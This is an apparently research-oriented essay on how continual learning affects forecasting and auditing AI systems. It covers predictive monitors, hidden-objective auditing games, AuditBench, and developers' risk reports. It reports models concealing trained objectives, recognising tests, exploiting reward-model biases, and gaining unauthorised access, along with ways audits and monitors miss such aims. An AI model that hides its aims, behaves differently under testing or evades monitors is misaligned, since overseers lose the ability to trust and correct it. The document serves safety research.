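The breeding analogy weakens the case for lock-in when developers keep control of the reward and notice what it is producing. Cursor did both when its coding model started asking too many questions. But history still matters when developers choose the target, as the model with two weights showed. A breeder also has to start from the animals that earlier breeding produced. After deployment, users, customers and the agent itself do much of the selecting. An agent that writes and selects its own notes is closer to Jansson's learners than to a dog in a breeding programme.

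Culture, too, sometimes has a designer. Sweden's rule of driving on the left had been locked in for generations, but the government changed it in a day because the rule was written down, everyone could see what had to change, and the authorities could make all drivers switch together. A developer has similar power over a shared text memory, but much less over a habit spread through the weights of many separately trained copies.

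## Predictability: what can be forecast about a system that keeps learning

If two firms can start with identical assistants and end up with opposite habits, a forecast made in January could easily be wrong about either assistant. But people want different things from a forecast. The payroll firm wants to know what its own assistant will do in June, which requires forecasting a single path. The developer, with perhaps a thousand such customers, may care more about how many assistants will have stopped reporting failing tests by then, which requires forecasting a distribution. A regulator might want a bound on the worst case, such as a guarantee that no copy will ever delete payroll records without permission, whatever its users do.

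Weather and climate show how a distribution can be predictable even when a path isn't. Nobody can say in January whether it will rain in Stockholm on 14 June, but we can say that June will be warmer than January and roughly how many of its days will be wet, because these depend mainly on the season and hardly at all on the exact state of the air in January. Similarly, in the Pólya urn, we can't predict where one assistant's share of asking will settle, but we know that across many assistants every share is equally likely.

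A distribution forecast needs stable conditions. If customers start using the assistant for a new kind of work, the old frequencies may no longer apply. The forecast also requires the copies to learn separately. If all thousand share a memory, one bad note can reach every copy, and the developer again has to forecast a single path.

Even an accurate forecast of how outcomes will be distributed across copies doesn't put a bound on what any one copy will do. If one copy in a thousand is likely to go wrong, the developer can plan for that but can't promise it won't happen. A bound has to hold for every possible learning history, so it usually has to come from a limit on the updates.

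### How small errors grow

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to forecasting a system that keeps learning. One is sensitive dependence, in which two almost identical states move apart at an exponential rate. An initial error of e₀ grows to e₀ × e^(λt) after *t* sessions, where λ is the growth rate, or Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, which happens at

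t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose λ is 0.1 per session, we know the assistant's starting state to within 0.001 on some scale, and we can tolerate an error of 0.1. The forecast then lasts 10 × ln 100, or about 46 sessions. The table gives the horizon in sessions for other values, with the same tolerance.

| Initial error | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 92 |
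| 0.0001 | 69 | 138 |

With λ at 0.1, a tenfold more precise measurement extends the forecast by only 23 sessions, and it can require a hundred times as many test cases. For example, if the assistant reports 90% of failing tests, measuring that share with a standard error of 0.001 takes 90,000 test cases, and reducing the error to 0.0001 takes 9 million.

The problem would remain even if we knew exactly how the system updates, because the error is in our estimate of the starting point. It can also remain when updates are random, since random systems can amplify small differences exponentially too. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider such amplification plausible for learning in context, in stored memory and in weights. But they argue from the theory of dynamical systems, not from measurements of deployed models, and the values of λ above are invented.

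Researchers have measured something like λ in artificial settings. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studied a loop in which a model with half a billion weights received a continuous version of its own output as its next input. In one run the exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small error would grow tenfold in about 25 steps. Yet the most probable token kept repeating the same seven-token cycle, so it was easy to predict even though the internal state was chaotic. Chaos in a system's state therefore doesn't always make its behaviour unpredictable.

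Language models normally produce one definite token at a time, which can hide small differences for a while. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), the internal difference between two nearly identical runs of a reasoning model shrank until they chose different tokens, and then the runs diverged quickly. These jumps prevented a reliable estimate of a single exponent for the whole process. A small difference might similarly have no effect on an assistant's memory until it changes whether the assistant saves a note.

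The best evidence on changes to weights comes from *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025), which took two copies of a small image-recognition network, altered one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Altering a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions. The same alterations had much less effect after only 0.5% of training.

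Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, which is reassuring because continual learning starts from a trained model. However, longer pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning. The distance between copies didn't grow exponentially, so the horizon formula would have been wrong for these networks. The formula describes what to expect if a system is chaotic, and we don't yet know whether deployed systems are.

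### Several places to settle

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors. Each has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, and tests in one basin reveal nothing about the others. For example, the payroll assistant that favoured its most common habit could end up asking either 91% or 2% of the time, depending on where it started. If a developer simulates 500 firms that all start at 80%, every one will settle near 91%, and simulating 5,000 more from the same start won't reveal the 2% outcome.

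Chaos and multiple attractors can each make a system hard to predict, and a system can have one without the other. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a Hopfield network, which stores several patterns and settles on one of them depending on where it starts. It has many attractors but isn't chaotic. They suggest that stored memories could create attractors in AI systems by influencing what a system retrieves next. The filters in Jansson's models of culture have a similar effect because they favour traits that fit the ones already there.

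Language models show something like attractors within a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Whatever the topic, each model's debates ended in a characteristic region of a space that represents the meaning of text, so knowing which model was talking helped predict where a conversation would go. The other participant mattered too. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano easily adopted its partners' style. The models carried nothing over from one conversation to the next, so we can't infer from this experiment where months of learning would lead.

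Some attractors are temporary, such as the loops in which a language model repeats the same text. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) studied these loops in two older model families. The chance of escape at each step depended on e^(−gap/T), where the gap is the difference in score between the repeated token and the next-highest-scoring one, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The gap grew as the loop continued, then levelled off. This lets us forecast how often loops will break, but not when a particular loop will.

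Proving that an obstacle to prediction exists is much easier than ruling it out. One pair of nearly identical runs that diverge exponentially demonstrates sensitive dependence, and one run that settles somewhere new demonstrates another attractor. Ruling out either one would take a proof that covers every state the system could reach, including states that no test has produced.

This asymmetry is a serious problem for anyone who wants a worst-case bound, but a smaller one for someone forecasting a distribution. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent simulations that represent ordinary use well, and none ends badly. The developer can then be 95% confident that the true rate of bad outcomes is below about 0.3%. That bound might be good enough with a thousand customers, but with a million it would allow about 3,000 bad outcomes. It also provides no protection against an attacker who searches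 for the rare history that leads to one.

### Sandboxes and monitors

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two forecasting tools. The first is a sandbox in which many copies of a system learn over many simulated sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next step. At intervals, they switch learning off, test each copy's capabilities and propensities, and then switch learning back on. For the payroll assistant, the sandbox could simulate six months of work at 200 imaginary firms.

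The resulting records can then serve as training data for a predictive monitor. Each example contains a system's state, the interactions that followed and the behavioural profile that evaluators then measured. The monitor only needs to learn which states and experiences tend to lead to which profiles, not how the system works internally. After release, it would forecast a real assistant's profile, estimate its own uncertainty and flag cases that were becoming hard to predict. For long-range forecasts, it would also have to predict how the assistant's behaviour changes the inputs it receives.

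Both tools depend on the sandbox resembling real use. If small differences grow quickly, simulated histories may not predict real ones well, and a monitor can't learn about an attractor that no simulation reached. A system might also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite only one working example of a predictive monitor, from a study of learning within a single session.

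### What researchers have forecast so far

That study is *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025). It gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights up to 128 example answers in the style of some persona, such as a psychopath, and measured how likely the next answer was to fit that persona. The researchers also pushed the models towards or away from the persona by adding a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. They treated the model as a Bayesian learner deciding between the persona and its normal character:

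log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here *b* is the model's initial leaning, *m* is the strength of the steering and *N* is the number of examples. The constants *a*, γ and α come from fitting the formula to data, and α makes each extra example count for less than the one before.

With no steering and invented values of −4 for *b*, 1 for γ and 0.5 for α, the log odds of a persona-like answer after N examples are √N − 4. The probability of such an answer is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. A large change in behaviour can therefore be predictable even when it happens over fairly few examples.

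The formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities and 0.97 with the number of examples at which the persona took over. But the held-out cases differed in steering strength, so Bigelow and colleagues were interpolating between known results rather than predicting the effects of longer histories. All the examples also pointed towards the same persona, and the formula fits average behaviour better than individual responses.

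Researchers can use steering vectors for character traits, also called persona vectors, to monitor a model as well as to steer it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that indicates how close a model is to its usual assistant character, and reports that some ordinary conversations make models drift away from that character. Tracking a model's position along this direction could provide an early warning, though drift is easier to detect than to forecast.

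*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to forecast the effect of fine-tuning before it happens. The method averages a model's internal activity over the training examples and adds the result to the model's activity while it answers test questions. The training data looked harmless but could give models a preference for a particular animal, leader or place. The table shows how often a model with 14 billion weights named each one as its favourite.

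| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Two of the forecasts were close, one was far too low and one was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, whereas a real forecaster would have to choose the strength in advance. Still, neither searching the data for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to read it detected any of these shifts.

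*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tried a broader version of the task, with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. The aim was to predict whether fine-tuning would significantly increase a given failure. An AI auditor examines the dataset, and a second step scores how strongly the data pushes towards that failure and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical model combines these scores with how common the failure was in other training runs and how often the model already showed it.

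Chen and colleagues' method for forecasting whether training will increase a given failure was right 69.7% of the time on stronger models and datasets not used to build it, compared with 50% for guessing. Given one case in which a failure increased and one in which it didn't, the method ranked them correctly about 80% of the time. Leading AI models did much worse when asked for a forecast directly, and models that forecast their own changes did worse than chance. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and each forecast covered one round of training on about 1,000 examples. A system that learns continually might go through hundreds of rounds, most of them on data that doesn't exist yet.

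OpenAI has forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. When the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

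The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. These forecasts were for a new release rather than a model that learns in use, but Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gave the models may explain some of this variation.

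Rare failures need a different method, because small tests usually miss them. If one response in 100,000 is harmful, 1,000 tests have a 1% chance of revealing a harmful response, but 100,000 uses have a 63% chance of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated the probability *p* that each test query would produce a harmful answer, even when *p* was tiny. Among the riskiest queries, −log(−log *p*) rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The paper extended that line from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast *p* for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000.

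The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method assumes that test and real queries come from the same distribution and that the model doesn't change. It estimates the worst query likely to occur in a given number of uses, which isn't a bound on the worst query possible.

### Motivations and coherent goals

All of these forecasts concern behaviour, and motivations are harder to forecast in at least one way. Researchers can train a monitor to predict propensities by testing systems after they learn and comparing the results with its predictions. No test can establish a system's true motivations, so researchers have no equivalent results for training a monitor to predict them. For example, a monitor that learned only from cases in which two assistants with different motives both asked questions couldn't predict when their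 behaviour would differ.

Motivations might change more slowly than propensities. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, while people hold on more tightly to those at the centre, such as fundamental values. The talk raises the possibility that neural networks already learn in a similar way. If so, the best forecast might be that a system's motivations will stay the same. This is only a suggestion, and emergent misalignment is some evidence against it.

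A coherent long-term goal would make some things easier to predict. If the payroll assistant cared above all about closing tickets, we could expect it to close them at an unfamiliar firm with unfamiliar tools, and to try again after a setback. We would find it harder to predict how it would close them, especially if it was better than us at finding shortcuts. And if behaving well for now was the best way to get more access later, its record of good behaviour would mislead us, so coherence mainly helps a forecaster who already knows the goal.

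Current models may not be that coherent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it gives the same wrong answer every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. In tests of science questions, coding and safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest, although this latter trend was noisy.

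Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. We might be able to forecast how often such accidents will happen, but not when or how. However, a system that makes inconsistent errors could still have a stable goal and be unreliable at difficult tasks. Memory could also make errors more consistent. If the assistant saves a wrong guess as a note and keeps following it, it will repeat what began as a random mistake.

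## Auditability: what a test of motivations shows, and for how long

Unlike a forecast of later behavior, an audit describes what a system is like when it is tested. But the payroll firm wants to rely on a January audit of its assistant until June, so the auditor's conclusion must also be true of the system the programmers use during those months.

In full, an audit of motivation concludes that this checkpoint, in these situations, is moved by these aims. For example, an auditor might conclude that the January assistant, when it gets an ambiguous request, asks questions in order to find out what the programmer meant. Applying that conclusion to the deployed assistant requires three assumptions:

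- The assistant is in the state that the auditor tested, with the same weights, memories and instruction files.
- The firm's work resembles the situations in the tests.
- No later update has changed the aims that the audit describes.

If a model is frozen and runs with the same instructions as in the tests, only the assumption about situations is in serious doubt. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges that an assessment generally can't cover every situation that might arise in use. Anthropic partly makes up for this by including data from real work inside the company. It expects the remaining risk of this kind to come from changes in use, such as new software around the model that brings out previously unseen behaviour.

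With continual learning, all three assumptions can fail. The assumption about state might fail on the first day, when the assistant reads a project file that the auditor never saw.

### How the conclusion decays

Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent trials and the assistant passes all of them. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing every trial would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 in situations like those in the tests. More trials would lower this bound, but it would still apply only to the checkpoint tested.

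Now let *q* be the chance that an update changes something the audit's conclusion depends on. The chance that none of the first *n* updates has done so is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1%, this falls to one half after about 693 updates. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that an evaluation of a system that learns in use has a "half-life", and this formula is the simplest version of that idea. The table converts the half-life into time for two update cycles, the five-hour cycle Cursor uses to retrain its coding model and a daily one.

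| Chance that an update matters | Updates until the odds are even | One update every five hours | One update a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 14 days | 10 weeks |
| 0.1% | 693 | 144 days | 1.9 years |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 4 years | 19 years |

Saved memories count as updates too. An assistant that saves ten notes every working day would reach 693 in about 14 weeks.

The formula gives the chance that the audit still describes the system. If the audit no longer describes it, the system may have become better or worse.

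The values of *q* are invented, and measuring the real one would take a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is below 0.1%, researchers would have to examine about 3,000 updates and find no relevant change in any of them. If a relevant change makes the assistant fail 1% of the time, they would need about 300 tests per update to have a 95% chance of noticing it, or about 900,000 tests in total.

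Both calculations also assume independence, which is doubtful. If the auditor generated the 3,000 test cases from 30 templates and the assistant treats all the cases from one template alike, there are only 30 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

Updates may also depend on each other, because they come from the same users and rewards. Suppose that updates never matter at half the firms and each have a 0.2% chance of mattering at the other half. The average chance per update is still 0.1%, but after 3,000 updates about 50% of the audits still hold, compared with 5% if every firm had the average risk.

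Gradual drift doesn't fit the formula. Suppose each update lowers the share of failing tests that the assistant reports by 0.05 percentage points, and the firm would object to a fall of 10 points. No single update matters much, but after 200 of them the audit's conclusion will certainly be wrong, so the audit expires after a set number of updates instead of having a half-life. Checkpoints with matching test results can also respond differently to the same update, so two systems with equally good audits may have different values of *q*.

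### How often auditors find a hidden aim

How long an audit stays valid only matters if it was right to begin with. Researchers test auditors by giving a model a hidden aim and asking people or AI agents to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated investigator, which could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's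 internals, solved the same game 13% of the time under realistic conditions.

One game can't show which methods work in general, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models to audit. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models learned their behaviour from either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained them not to confess, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

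An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The table shows the effect of adding various tools to ordinary chat.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
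| A helper model that supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that supplies raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Some tools misled the investigator. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on those. It also left good tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write a tool's raw text itself, it never tried the tool.

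How a model acquired its behaviour mattered at least as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. Weight updates in deployment would mostly come from records of work, which resemble demonstrations more than documents, but ordinary work doesn't usually train a model to conceal what it has learned.

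The success rates are probably lower than a current audit would achieve, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest investigator available in late 2026. But they may be too high for an audit looking for drift. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour may be easier to detect than a tendency that develops more diffusely, as drift does.

### Testing behaviour when every copy is different

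A tool like Petri can put a frozen model through thousands of scenarios, and the results apply to every copy. When each copy has its own memory, the auditor has to decide which memories to include in the tests. Invented memories may not resemble the ones that build up in real work. The auditor could instead copy a real assistant and its memory, but that tests only one customer's assistant. Running 3,000 trials for each of 1,000 customers would take 3 million trials.

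Testing a random sample of customers' assistants would take less work and give the developer a good estimate of how common a problem is, but it wouldn't tell a firm outside the sample whether its own assistant has it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the possibility that companies will just test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The paper expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough when updates are text-based and tightly bounded.

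A test can easily miss a trigger. In AuditBench, the investigator rarely identified the models that praised only Anthropic researchers when it could only chat with them. When it had a tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation, it identified two of them in 15 and 14 of 16 runs, because they invented users who worked at Anthropic. A trigger that comes from continual learning could be far more obscure, such as a mention of the March payslip error at one firm.

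Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools showed that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural testing without writing this down. This problem also affects frozen models, and its size is disputed. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview's internal activity to make tests seem more realistic, risky behaviour didn't increase.

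Continual learning could make the problem worse. The Oxford Martin post suggests that a model may learn from its interactions to recognise formal queries and systematic probing, and become more careful around them. Auditors can avoid contributing to this by testing a copy of the assistant and then deleting it, so that the working assistant never learns from the tests.

### Inspecting internals and comparing checkpoints

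After each update, an auditor could check whether the parts of the network that produce refusals are still there, instead of testing refusals again. The Oxford Martin post proposes this and gives the example of an auditor who has identified 50 internal features behind refusal. Checking 50 features would take much less work than sampling from all possible prompts, so the auditor could do it after every batch of updates. It might also reveal damage before behaviour changes.

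The post calls this a research gap because current methods describe a fixed network, and we lack mature ways to follow its parts through learning. A feature could survive an update while the rest of the network comes to use it differently. Refusal is one of the easier cases, yet in Lu and colleagues' experiment, a known internal direction didn't clearly separate the copies with more durable refusals from the others. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a motivation like wanting to know what a programmer meant.

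In AuditBench, internal tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. A tool that works on the January checkpoint might therefore stop working on the June one, so the auditor would have to retest the tool as well as the model.

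Comparing two checkpoints suits continual learning better, because every weight update provides a before and an after. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. But training on a day of mixed work from thousands of users might not leave the clear trace that fine-tuning on a single subject does.

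The auditor also has to choose which checkpoints to compare. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow drift, for the same reason that penalizing each update separately can fail to limit the total change. A comparison with January's checkpoint would show the accumulated difference, but neither comparison can show whether the aims were good in January.

### Reading memories and training records

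The 2025 game suggests that training data can be an auditor's best evidence, though only one team worked without it, so luck may have affected the result. For a system that learns in use, the equivalent evidence is the record of its interactions and of what it retained from them. This record is hard to audit because there is so much to read.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an idea of the scale. During some cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first did a quick search of about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.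 A simple scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

So auditors can search a record again with a better method if the first search missed something. They can run a new behavioural test on an old model only if someone saved its checkpoint and memory. But a change of motivation may not leave signs as distinctive as the web addresses and similar signs that Anthropic could look for. Some traits can even pass between models through data that looks unrelated to them, so an auditor could read the whole record and still miss the cause.

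### What developers' risk reports cover

Some AI companies now publish reports that cite audits as evidence that a model is safe enough to deploy. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic found no unknown tendencies that would significantly raise the risk, and considered three explanations: the model has none, it hid them, or the tests failed to bring them out. Anthropic thought the first was the most likely and had moderate confidence in it. A system that changes in use could also have no such tendency during the tests but acquire one later.

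Anthropic discusses a version of this in the update's section on how misaligned aims or complex plans might spread between copies of the model. It argues that copies can communicate mainly through text, such as code and internal messages, which employees or automated monitors read. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably notice. Anthropic adds that Mythos Preview usually lacks the care and strategic skill to plan around the monitoring. This argument is reasonable when copies exchange readable text, but it would fail if they shared a memory that nobody could read.

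In the Redwood Research essay on risk reports, Mallen broadly agrees with Anthropic's assessment of the risk for this model, but objects that the later sections, including the overall assessment, never refer to it. He proposes that Anthropic add spread during deployment to its list of routes to serious harm, and that the overall assessment discuss whether the model's motivations will stay stable. He also doubts that a clean record in past deployments will be enough for future models, because the abilities that would make spread possible are improving.

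Mallen found no discussion of misalignment that spreads after release in documents from four other companies. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.1 and xAI's for Grok 4.1 contained no substantive analysis of loss of control. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave more evidence on monitoring, and Meta's report on Muse Spark assessed the overall risk. Mallen treats the Mythos update as the only exception, though Anthropic's earlier sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 had a section with the same title.

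The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has no heading about the spread of misalignment between copies. Headings are weak evidence of what a 186-page report contains, but *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of the report's argument, also omits this spread from its list of eight routes to catastrophe, which range from sabotaging safety research to undermining decisions within governments.

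The August report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. It considers it very unlikely that Anthropic has missed severe pervasive misalignment, partly because testing and use would probably have revealed it. It also rates the expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment as low, but with less confidence. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, so context-dependent misalignment might be just as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

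Continual learning gives another reason not to rely heavily on the distinction between context-dependent and pervasive misalignment. Suppose an agent adopts a bad aim in one unusual session and saves it to a file that every later session reads. Misalignment that was context-dependent when Anthropic tested the model is now pervasive. Finding no pervasive misalignment in those tests would be no evidence against this change.

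An outside review of the report could examine this reasoning but couldn't check whether the deployed model still matched it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions. METR expects its later reviews to have different terms.

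### Evidence that only a learning system provides

Continual learning may also help auditors. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that if an agent keeps its memories in plain language, a monitor can read what the agent has learned as well as its current reasoning and actions. Memories stored as internal activity rather than as text might also be easier to interpret than the rest of the network, if each one corresponds to a particular piece of text.

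Memory could also improve an agent's reports about itself. Even an honest model can't accurately explain why it acted as it did once its earlier reasoning is no longer in its context window, and some developers remove that reasoning as soon as the model has answered. An agent that remembers its past conduct could give a better account, and the auditor could compare a sample of its answers with the logs. Memory would improve an honest agent's reports much more than a dishonest one's, because a dishonest agent could use the same memories to make up a more convincing story.

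A commenter on the essay suggests that what an agent chooses to remember may reveal its values better than its outputs do, and be harder to fake. The payroll assistant that saved a trick for closing tickets, but not a programmer's warning about hard-to-maintain code, would reveal something about its aims. An auditor would need the full session as well as the note to see what the assistant left out, and would have to account for the developer's instructions about what to save. An agent that knew people read its notes could also tailor them to those readers.

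Auditors can get around part of that problem by experimenting with the notes. They could make two copies of the June assistant, replace one note in the first copy with unrelated text of the same length, much as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiments on memory, and give both copies the same tasks. If the copies behave alike, the note probably has little effect on those tasks, whatever it says about the assistant's values. If the first copy stops pursuing something across many kinds of work, the note was part of the assistant's motivation. No equally simple experiment exists for a tendency that training has spread through billions of weights. An aim that an agent picked up in deployment and stored as text may therefore be easier to audit than one it had at release.

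## Limits on updates, readable memory and rules for re-testing

A developer who wants an audit to stay valid can test the system again after it changes, or limit the changes so that the old results still apply. Either way, someone has to decide when an updated system no longer counts as the one the auditor tested. If every saved note made the payroll assistant a new system, the firm would need several audits a day, but if no update ever did, the January audit would still apply in June however much the assistant had changed.

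### When an updated system is still the audited one

One option is to measure how far the weights have moved since the audit. This takes little computation and no test questions, but the distance is always zero for an assistant that learns only by saving notes. The direction of the change also matters. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, preference training moved the weights of two copies by almost the same amount but weakened one copy's refusals considerably more than the other's.

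*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier research into "safety basins", which are regions of possible weights within which a model keeps refusing harmful requests. Small changes to the weights make little difference inside a basin, but refusals collapse abruptly at its edge. The paper also cites a finding that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can compromise a model's safety. One explanation, from earlier work cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which later training can easily change.

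We could instead compare behaviour, for example with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the January and June answers, but the result depends on which prompts we use. Suppose the assistant's chance of deleting a payroll record rises from 1% to 99% on one prompt in 1,000. The divergence is 4.5 on that prompt but only 0.0045 averaged over all prompts. If the assistant also starts opening 60% of its answers with a greeting instead of 50%, that harmless change alone gives an average divergence of 0.020, more than four times as much.

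Models at a similar distance from their originals can also differ in how often they comply with harmful requests. In one of Bach and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model with a divergence of 0.17 from its original complied with 5.8% of harmful requests, while a Llama model with a divergence of 0.14 complied with 15.1%.

Regulators have tended to use another criterion, which is whether the change was part of a plan approved in advance. The payroll firm's plan might allow the assistant to save notes about code and to retrain each month on edits that programmers accepted. Any other change, however small, would require a new audit. The table applies the three criteria to updates that are small or routine but have large effects.

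| Update | Distance in weights | Distance in behaviour | Approved plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ten harmful examples | Probably too small to trigger a new audit | Large if the tests include harmful requests | Outside the plan, if someone checks the data |
| A note saying that the firm has waived security reviews | Zero | Large if the tests involve security reviews | Outside the plan, if someone reads the notes |
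| A month of ordinary training that weakens refusals | May look normal | Large if the tests include harmful requests | Inside the plan, unless the plan sets a minimum refusal rate |

A plan with tests attached covers more of these cases than any single measure of distance. But an update could follow the plan, barely change the weights and leave every tested answer the same while altering why the assistant gives those answers.

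### Keeping alignment through a sequence of tasks

Bach and colleagues tested several ways of limiting the damage from ordinary training. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion weights on four datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage, they measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The table shows the average success rate over the four stages and three runs.

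| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions in the weights for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
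| A selected fifth of the examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The penalty on behaviour is the usual way to limit how far a model moves from a tested checkpoint, but it barely helped here. It had little effect on task scores in two of the models and improved them by about two points in the third, so it may have been too weak. Elcock and colleagues halved drift with a strong penalty of the same kind, but a strong penalty also restricts changes the developer wants.

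Selecting the training examples worked best. Bach and colleagues calculated each example's gradient, which is the direction and size of the weight change it would produce, and kept the 20% of examples whose gradients were closest to the median size. Examples with large gradients did the most harm. They were often questions with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to write long ones, so a developer couldn't have found them by searching the data for harmful content. Smaller steps alone were not enough, because capping the size of each gradient while keeping every example reduced the success rate in Qwen2.5 only to 31.2%.

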